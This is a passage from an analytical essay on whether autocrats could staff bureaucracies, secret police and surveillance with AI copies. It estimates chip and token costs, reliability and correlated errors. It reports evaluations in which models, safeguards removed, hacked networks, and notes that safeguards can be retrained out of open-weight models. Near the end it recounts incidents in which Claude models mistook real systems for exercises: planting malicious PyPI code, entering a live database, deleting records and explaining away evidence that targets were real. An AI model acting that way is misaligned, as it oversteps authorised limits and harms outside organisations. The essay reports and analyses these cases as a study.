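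Nagawa and Lian disagree about how far monitoring can secure officials' obedience. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who delay, leak and refuse as quiet protectors of democracy, and warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies take new legal measures. If she is right, a ruler could suppress refusal without replacing anyone. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still need people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler who learns that his police chief is plotting still needs someone to arrest the chief. Zero Trust supports Lian's view, since the officials it exposed were powerful enough to get it withdrawn.

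### Staff and public consent

A ruler with all the staff he wanted would still need the public to work, pay taxes and mostly obey the law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson said that leaders of a military coup run a higher risk that the rest of the government and important businesses will refuse to "play ball".

The Forethought report suggests that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. This goes well beyond the six premises, because the copies would have to replace dock workers, farmers and nurses as well as the ruler's own officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more narrowly that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader manage with a much smaller coalition of supporters, and that police drones and robots could suppress uprisings. Drones might clear protesters from a square,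 but that would not get them back to work. A government funded by oil can tolerate the lost work more easily than one funded by income tax.

Replacing officials with copies would also take away people's hope of a government job. The Qing dynasty probably lost public support for this reason when it ended the civil service examinations.

### A secret police founded in a week

A ruler might want a new secret police force within a week. It would have to read messages and reports, decide who is dangerous, plan arrests and carry them out. Software already does some of the surveillance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that despots could use AI to track their opponents with far fewer resources than the Stasi, the East German secret police, needed for human surveillance, since nobody has to pay a program to read text messages (CNAS, 2020).

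The speed comes from premise 3, since the ruler skips recruitment and training. He also avoids the recruiting problem that Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601 had, because copies have no careers to protect or rescue. Whether a model will do this work depends on how its developers trained it.

Premise 5 matters more here than in a tax office, because a secret police force watches everyone else, including the ruler's guards. But a week is too short for careful testing, so the premise helps the ruler only if someone he trusts has already vetted the model. Premise 6 is also doubtful, since the engineers who set up the system that week would know what it could monitor and how to block its monitoring.

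Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because someone has to make the arrests in person. If human police officers do this, the copies only run the headquarters and give orders to people, so Lian's objection applies again. The ruler would have a complete secret police without recruiting anyone only if robots could make arrests.

### A purge with same-day replacements

Suppose Stalin could have filled every vacancy in the Red Army on the day his purge created it. For this to be possible, premise 4 would have to hold for every kind of job, including the senior ones that are hardest to fill. Premise 5 would also have to hold in a strong form, because a ruler who dismisses officials out of distrust gains nothing by replacing them with staff he cannot trust.

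The six premises omit the job-specific knowledge that a same-day purge requires. A dismissed official knows which contractor cheats, what his predecessor promised the neighbouring district and which of his own reports were false. The model's weights contain general skills but none of this knowledge, so the replacement would be capable but unfamiliar with the post. It could catch up quickly if the official had left good records. It could also do so if the ruler's software had been following his work for a year, so monitoring an official may be the best way to prepare to replace him.

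The power to replace officials with copies would affect them even if the ruler never used it. The former tsarist officers of 1918 had bargaining power because the army could not manage without them. An official whom a copy could replace within a day has much less. Zakharov's model suggests that he might also become more loyal, since the next ruler would have copies too and be less likely to want him. But an official who expects the present ruler to replace him anyway has little reason to take risks for that ruler.

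Turan Shah's mamluk officers killed him before he could replace them. A ruler who could replace his officers in an afternoon would give them less time to organise, but he would be safe only if the replacements took control of the weapons just as quickly.

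## What it costs to run the copies

Under premise 3, a ruler pays only for running the copies. Running them takes chips, and a ruler who wants a million officials at work this afternoon needs enough chips by then to run them all at once.

A company that has just trained a leading model has plenty of chips, since it can run the model on the ones it used for training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that such chips could run "millions" of copies, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Others have to buy or rent chips, and the number they need depends on how much computing one official's work takes, estimates of which differ enormously.

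### Counting workers in tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match. It divided the number of tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, processed in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways, from hardware and from usage. OpenAI was running its models on computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch assumed the chips reached 5 to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sent about 4 billion messages a day of perhaps 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch added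 a quarter for outside developers who build on the model. It settled on 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token's worth of human thought, so Epoch also used data from METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

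Epoch combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and METR's tasks were in software, so it provides little evidence about how many tokens it takes to settle a land dispute or inspect a prison.

Two numbers in Epoch's article do not match its other figures. Epoch says an older method gives a result 500 times smaller than the 7 million, but it is only 60 or 70 times smaller. That method divides the available computing by what a human brain is thought to use, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. The error exaggerates how far apart the methods are. Epoch also converts Google's 980 trillion tokens a month into 35 trillion a day, when it is nearer 32 trillion, but this hardly matters.

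### One million officials

Suppose a ruler wants to replace one million desk officials. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents do the work of 7 million people. One chip therefore does the work of about 15 people, and replacing a million officials would take about 70,000 chips. Epoch lists an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, as having the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity. A data centre a tenth the size could replace the million officials, and would cost about $3.5 billion to build and draw up to 110 megawatts.

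He could also pay for the work by the token. Epoch used a price of $10 per million tokens. The table shows the yearly cost at that price for 250 working days, under different assumptions about how many tokens a day of an official's work takes.

| Tokens per official per day | Basis | H100-equivalents for a million officials | Cost per official per year | Cost for a million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
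| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 6,000 | $600 | $0.6 billion |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, low | 20,000 | $2,000 | $2 billion |
| 2.7 million | Epoch's median | 70,000 | $6,800 | $6.8 billion |
| 8 million | METR tasks, high | 200,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion |

The METR rows, which range from $2 billion to $20 billion, deserve the most weight because they are based on work a model has actually done. Whether that is cheap depends on the country, since tokens cost about the same everywhere but officials' wages vary. A government that pays its clerks $50,000 a year would save money in every row. One that pays them $3,000 would save only in the top two, though it might still prefer copies for their loyalty if it could be sure of it.

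Buying the chips may be much cheaper than paying by the token. If a $3.5 billion data centre lasted five years, it would cost $700 million a year before electricity and staff, compared with $6.8 billion a year at the rental price. The ruler would also need a model's weights. Companies with the best models generally sell access and keep the weights, so he would probably have to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. He could also use the same chips day and night, for example to check tax returns during the day and read intercepted messages at night.

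The ruler cannot get new chips running on the day he needs them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware working, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. A secret police founded in a week, or a purge with same-day replacements, would therefore have to run on chips already installed. The ruler would have to keep tens of thousands of them idle in case he fell out with his officials, or take them away from other work.

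### Where the billions come from

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups gives much larger numbers. It estimates that AI companies could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, though its main text has the more cautious "millions or billions". A copy can work around the clock, about five times the hours of an employee, so Davidson and his co-authors estimate that these copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

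They assume that AI able to surpass top human experts would need no more computation than a human brain does. On 2025 hardware, this assumption lowers the count, so it can't by itself explain the gap between 7 million and several billion copies. This is the brain method again, which gives about 116,000 copies on OpenAI's chips, compared with 7 million from counting tokens. A billion copies would be about 8,600 times as many as 116,000.

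Most of the 8,600-fold increase has to come from more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,000. The company used about 44% of its chips to run copies in 2025, so using all of them would add a factor of 2.3. Epoch assumed that chips run at 5 to 30% of their rated speed, so running them at full speed would add a factor of between 3 and 20. Together, these give roughly 0.9 to 5 billion copies. Forethought's researchers may have reached their range another way, but any method has to account for the 8,600-fold increase.

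Five more years of fourfold growth would be hard to achieve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the leading companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't keep doing once they use most of them. To keep up the pace after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

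The two counts also assume workers of different ability. Epoch's 7 million can do what GPT-5 could do in 2025, while Forethought's billions would outdo the best human strategists, weapons designers and administrators. Nobody knows how much computation such a system would need. It could be far more than a brain uses, or less.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, give a newer estimate that falls between the two. They used shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to project how many chips the industry would make from 2025 through 2027. Multiplying by the number of agents each chip can run at once gave tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents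 using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

By Li and Bye's figures, a fifth of that computing would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current rates. A fifth of the agents would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time employees, so one employee's hours would cost between $19,000 and $190,000 a year. This is roughly ten times the cost in the table's METR rows. Speed probably explains part of the difference, because an agent can do far more in an hour than a person can, and a ruler would then need fewer agents than the officials they replaced. Still, at the upper figure, labour from the best AI would be far from free.

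### Officials who think for longer

The table assumes that each official thinks about as hard as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. A model can often do better if it produces more tokens before answering, trying several approaches and checking its work. Ord points out that this reduces the number of copies a company can run. If the company improves its model by spending 100 times more inference compute on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

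For the million officials, this raises the number of chips needed from 70,000 to 7 million. At New Carlisle's prices they would cost $350 billion, and they would need about 11 gigawatts, nearly six times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The chip industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so one government's staff would take a third of the total. Only 12 to 16 million of those were running, with others still awaiting installation, so the share of working chips would be closer to half. Renting by the token would cost about $680 billion a year.

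A ruler wouldn't need to pay this for every clerk. As Ord notes, a user can adjust the computing to the task, spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy one. If 1% of the million officials used 100 times as much computing as the rest, the ruler would need about 140,000 chips, or twice the original number. If 10% did, he would need about 760,000. He could afford a small elite of very careful copies but not a whole bureaucracy of them, much as the Red Army could give three more years of schooling to captains and majors but not to every lieutenant.

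It is less clear that the extra thinking would help with the jobs a ruler cares about most. Ord expects it to help most with work that takes people a long time and where the answer can be checked objectively, as in much mathematics and programming. Planning a railway might qualify, but deciding whether a governor is lying probably does not, because more reasoning can't replace a fact the governor has hidden. Many methods also stop improving after a certain amount of computing, although developers keep raising that limit.

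Ord also concludes that when running a model costs far more than training it, stealing the weights saves the thief only the smaller part of the total cost. The same applies to a ruler who downloads a model for free, because he must still pay for every hour his AI officials work.

### Prices and chips since 2025

Epoch's price of $10 per million tokens is already out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, which they call the price of thought, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, an OpenAI model from January 2025 answered doctoral-level science questions with 75% accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents each.

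If office work followed the same curve, the ruler's $2 to $20 billion would become $150 million to $1.5 billion after one year, but that price would buy him a year-old model. The cost of a given level of ability falls about 75-fold a year just after that level first appears, and less than fivefold a year two years later, so someone who always wants the newest model pays the high early price each time. An old model may be good enough for a licensing office, but a ruler who fears a rival with a better model, whether abroad or in his own security services, has a reason to keep paying for the newest. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

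The number of tokens per task is rising too. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Agents mostly reread earlier text. Software can store that text so that rereading it costs little, but storing it takes memory, which is in short supply.

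Chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A government buying AI labor in 2026 has to bid against companies that also want it.

The stock of chips has still grown quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would take it from 20 million in late 2025 to some 66 million by the end of 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, reaching about 50 million by the same date. The 7 million chips for the hard-thinking bureaucracy would then be about a tenth to a seventh of the world's supply, down from a third in late 2025. Broadcom, which helps make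 Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, which is enough for 28 staffs of a million at Epoch's median.

Even these counts may understate the change. H100-equivalents compare chips by the peak speed on their specification sheets, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If AI officials used 100 times as much computation to reason, about three years of 4.6-fold growth would make up for it, provided that other buyers didn't use the new capacity.

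### Who holds the chips

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The rest of the world shares the remaining 18%, which is about 9 million H100-equivalents if the world has 50 million. The ruler of a middling country could plausibly get 70,000 of them but has no chance of getting 7 million.

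A few companies have most of the AI computing capacity in the United States. Google owns about a quarter of the world's capacity and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five largest developers were using in December 2025. The last column converts this into officials at the median of 15 per chip, assuming that a developer stopped all its research and used every chip to run them.

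| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Officials it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3–2.2 million | 25 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million | 23 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8–1.7 million | 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million | 15 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.6–0.7 million | 9 million |

Any of the five companies has enough chips to staff a large state. All five are within an American president's jurisdiction, but most other rulers would have to rent from foreign firms, which brings its own risks, or get chips some other way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At New Carlisle's all-in cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 60,000 H100-equivalents. The actual number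 could be higher because the all-in cost covers more than chips, or lower because smugglers presumably charge extra. Export controls can keep a government from building the best models and still leave it with enough smuggled hardware to run a million AI clerks.

### Break-ins and cameras

Rulers need specialists as well as clerks, and some specialist work done by AI now has a known price per job. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated corporate network the institute had built, in all 12 runs without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

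The conditions favoured the model, because the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. But the network had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In response to the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

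A ruler who wants to spy on his ministers needs a model that will do it, so safeguards matter as much to him as price. He can get around them with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it to remove them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Expert hackers are scarce, and a government that could hire only a handful can now buy this kind of attack for less than an expert earns in a week.

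Surveillance is the other job where copying matters, because it takes so many watchers. Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay on automated firms supplied the economic case for premise 3, estimated in March 2026 what it would cost for AI to read every camera feed in the United States. To illustrate his method with round numbers, suppose a country has 100 million cameras and a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens to read and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, a year of watching costs about $32 billion. Watching the same cameras around the clock would take more than 8 million people working in shifts, with 50 screens each.

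A rich state could afford that bill, and a 13-fold fall in a year would cut it to about $2.4 billion. But the bill is this low only with a cheap model. At $10 per million tokens, the same watching would cost over $3 trillion. The cheap model therefore has to be good enough to pick out the few frames that deserve a closer look, which a better model can then examine. Cameras also produce far more to read than an ordinary office does. In this example the model reads over 860 trillion tokens a day, about 45 times Epoch's figure for all of GPT-5's work in 2025.

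### Soldiers and police

AI copies can do desk work through a screen, but they would need robot bodies to replace soldiers and police. Forethought's report cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and operate, and that this could fall below $1 after manufacturers scale up production. A million robots working 2,000 hours a year would cost $36 billion at $18 an hour and $2 billion at $1. The copies in Epoch's median case cost about $3.40 an hour, so a robot guard could eventually be cheaper than an AI official doing desk work.

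These are prices for hardware, and Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every physical task. Even perfect robots would have to be built. A factory making 1,000 a day would take almost three years to make a million, and each one would need motors, batteries and metal. The robots would also need chips, either on board or in a data centre that they could reach reliably during a riot.

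In Stalin's story from Siberia, the villagers shrugged at a drowned man because men, unlike mares, were easy to replace. A ruler with AI staff could easily replace his generals but not his robot infantry. If a mob destroyed ten thousand of his robots, he could restart their software within minutes, but he would have to wait ten days for the factory to build new bodies.

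## Whether copies do the work reliably

Cheap copies help a ruler only if he can act on their work without redoing it. Premise 4 is that the copies can do the work, which requires several abilities that do not always go together. A model may be right most of the time but answer the same question differently on different days. It may also be accurate and consistent on familiar work but judge badly in situations nobody prepared it for.

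ShellBench, a test from November 2026, gives an idea of how accurately AI agents do ordinary office work on average. The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners gave agents 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million real requests, such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and sorting files. Each task came with a messy folder of emails, receipts and outdated records, and the testers planted malicious instructions in some folders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, finishing 62.5% of the tasks (Faisal 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). Across all 12 models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. A ministry staffed by such agents would get more than a third of its files back unfinished or wrong, and someone would have to find the faulty ones.

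### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, from Google, kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then made three variants of each question with different wording, objects or layout, which produced 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers.

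The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they earned credit for only 85.8% of question families. They solved every family at least once, so the shortfall came from inconsistency rather than inability. Faisal (2026) gives scores for individual models in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% on families, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

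Astra's two scores also imply that its mistakes cluster in a small number of families, which it gets wrong repeatedly. If each answer had a separate 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. This clustering helps a ruler who can find out which questions these are, but it also makes asking a second copy less likely to catch mistakes.

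*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This weakness would constantly affect a copy that watches a street through a camera, but rarely one that drafts letters. Reading every camera in a country is affordable only with a cheap model, and the cheaper models in the exam were generally less consistent than the best ones. However, the exam did not let models search the web or run code, which an AI official would normally be able to do.

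Inconsistency matters in government even when each answer is defensible, because two citizens with identical petitions may get different decisions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from robustness (coping with small changes in the task), predictability and safety. It found that larger models generally did better on robustness and safety but were often less consistent. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order.

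### Mistakes over many steps

Most official work takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The table gives the chance of finishing without a mistake for other cases.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
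| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that an agent never notices its own mistakes, but real agents notice some. If an agent repairs four out of five errors, its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99.6%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra's test break-ins, for example, each took hours, and all succeeded.

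AI agents are well suited to hacking because they can usually tell at once when an attempt has failed and try something else. Much office work lacks this immediate feedback. A copy that records land under the wrong owner gets no error message, and the mistake may surface years later when the real owner tries to sell. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so it recommends measuring the severity of errors as well as their number.

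### Mistakes that every copy makes

A large human staff has some protection against individual error because clerks rarely all make mistakes at once. Copies of one model have much less protection because their shared model can lead many of them to make the same mistake at the same time. This is called a correlated failure.

Suppose that *n* copies face the same question and each has a chance *p* of getting it wrong. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the number of errors is the sum of *n* individual variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of copies that err:

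*p*(1 − *p*)[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*].

As *n* grows, the 1/*n* term goes to zero, but *p*(1 − *p*)*r* remains. Adding more copies therefore does not reduce the error they share. In the table, a million copies receive the same badly worded decree, and each has a 2% chance of misreading it.

| Correlation *r* | Average number who misread it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 44,000 |
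| 0.5 | 20,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

With no correlation, the ruler can expect about 20,000 mistakes and plan for them. With a correlation of 0.5, very few copies make a mistake on most decrees, but occasionally a large share of them misread one. With a correlation of 1, either every copy misreads the decree or none does.

Asking several copies and taking a vote does not solve this. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same variance to calculate that a group of *n* agents is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. According to *Odds Law* (2026), this number can never exceed 1/*r*, so when the correlation *r* is 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. A big committee still reaches the right answer if the shared errors never make its members more likely to be wrong than right. When they do, the majority will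 be wrong no matter how many members vote.

Copies of one model probably make errors at least as similar as those of different models, which researchers have measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

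Models agreed even more on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because voting gives no way to tell which model is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent judges.

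A ruler also wants advice about the future, and three AI advisers from rival companies would be little better than one. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the exact figure may differ for newer ones.

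More recent evidence suggests that mixing models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured two models' similarity by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. They then scored how often the pair shared wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more often than expected. The score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The expected rate already includes shared mistakes on questions that mislead most models, so the scores understate the risk to a ruler, whose AI staff would get those questions wrong too.

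### A hundred plotters among a million officials

Spotting disloyal officials is one of the jobs a ruler would most like to give to copies, but it is among the hardest to do reliably. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system that predicts who is dangerous faces a "calibration dilemma" over where to set the threshold for calling a person risky. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime, while a high threshold spares more innocent people but misses more real threats.

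Suppose there are 100 plotters among a million officials, and a test catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent officials, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is guilty. Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same kind of calculation for a whole population and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the result. The table compares this test with some alternatives, all with invented error rates.

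| Test | Plotters caught | Innocent officials accused | Share of accused who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Same system, higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Better system: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| The 1% test, then an independent 1% test of everyone flagged | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| The 1% test, then a copy that repeats 60% of its false accusations | 98 | 6,000 | 2% |

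As Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, raising the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A better system can reduce both, however, so their arithmetic does not show the problem is permanent. A second test helps as much as a hundredfold improvement in the false-alarm rate if its errors are independent. A second copy reading the same files would not meet that condition, but a check on different evidence, such as bank records, might come closer. The ruler could also let a panel of models vote, but he would still have to choose how many votes amount to an accusation, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that shared errors can change the best number.

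Anastasopoulos and Lian's other two reasons for thinking the dilemma is permanent are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so a plotter who learns that private messages count against him will stop sending them. The people who supply the data also distort it. Local officials hide trouble when national leaders want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. Even a perfect system could not detect a plotter who behaves exactly like a loyal official until the day of the coup. The ruler would also struggle to measure the system's error rates, since he rarely learns who was plotting.

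Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence comes from China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic. A red code could confine someone to home, and people who got one by mistake often had no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Protests against covid controls spread across China that November, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or put pressure on some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strictness and sudden retreat "threshold whiplash".

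The Chinese case is good evidence that harsh, automatic rules cause resentment, but it is weaker evidence about AI that predicts disloyalty. The Henan incident happened because officials misused their control of the system, not because a threshold was badly set. That is a principal-agent problem, and obedient AI copies might have spared Beijing the embarrassment. The protesters were mostly angry about lockdowns, which the government could have imposed without software.

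The dilemma also depends on false accusations hurting the ruler badly. One of the main harms of Stalin's purge was that replacing the officers took years. A ruler with good copies could dismiss all 10,098 flagged officials, about 1% of his staff, and fill their posts with software, but he would still make about 10,000 enemies who know how his government works.

### A real network mistaken for an exercise

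Average scores come from tasks that someone designed and marked in advance. Officials also have to notice when a situation differs from the one their instructions describe, and Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had sometimes failed to do this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It set up an email account and published the package, which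 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated. It once noted that a security check "smells like the REAL internet", but explained this away one step later. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the output to be real in about 1% of its steps.

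Anthropic also replayed the session from chosen points with small changes. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly change what it did. It gave up its original way of uploading the package only when the output stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three steps in between. A law in a copy's opening instructions may be thousands of steps back by the time it matters, although Anthropic did not test gaps that long.

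The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the internet was real. In most of Anthropic's replays from that transcript, the model continued the attack.

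Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise, so these were failures of judgment rather than deliberate disobedience, which is a separate risk for a ruler. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because the models were told to hack and ran without the usual safeguards. But a ruler who used copies as spies would also tell them to hack, and he would probably have removed the safeguards. A copy that mistakes a real network for a simulated one could turn a training drill against a neighbouring country into an attack.

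### Human officials also err

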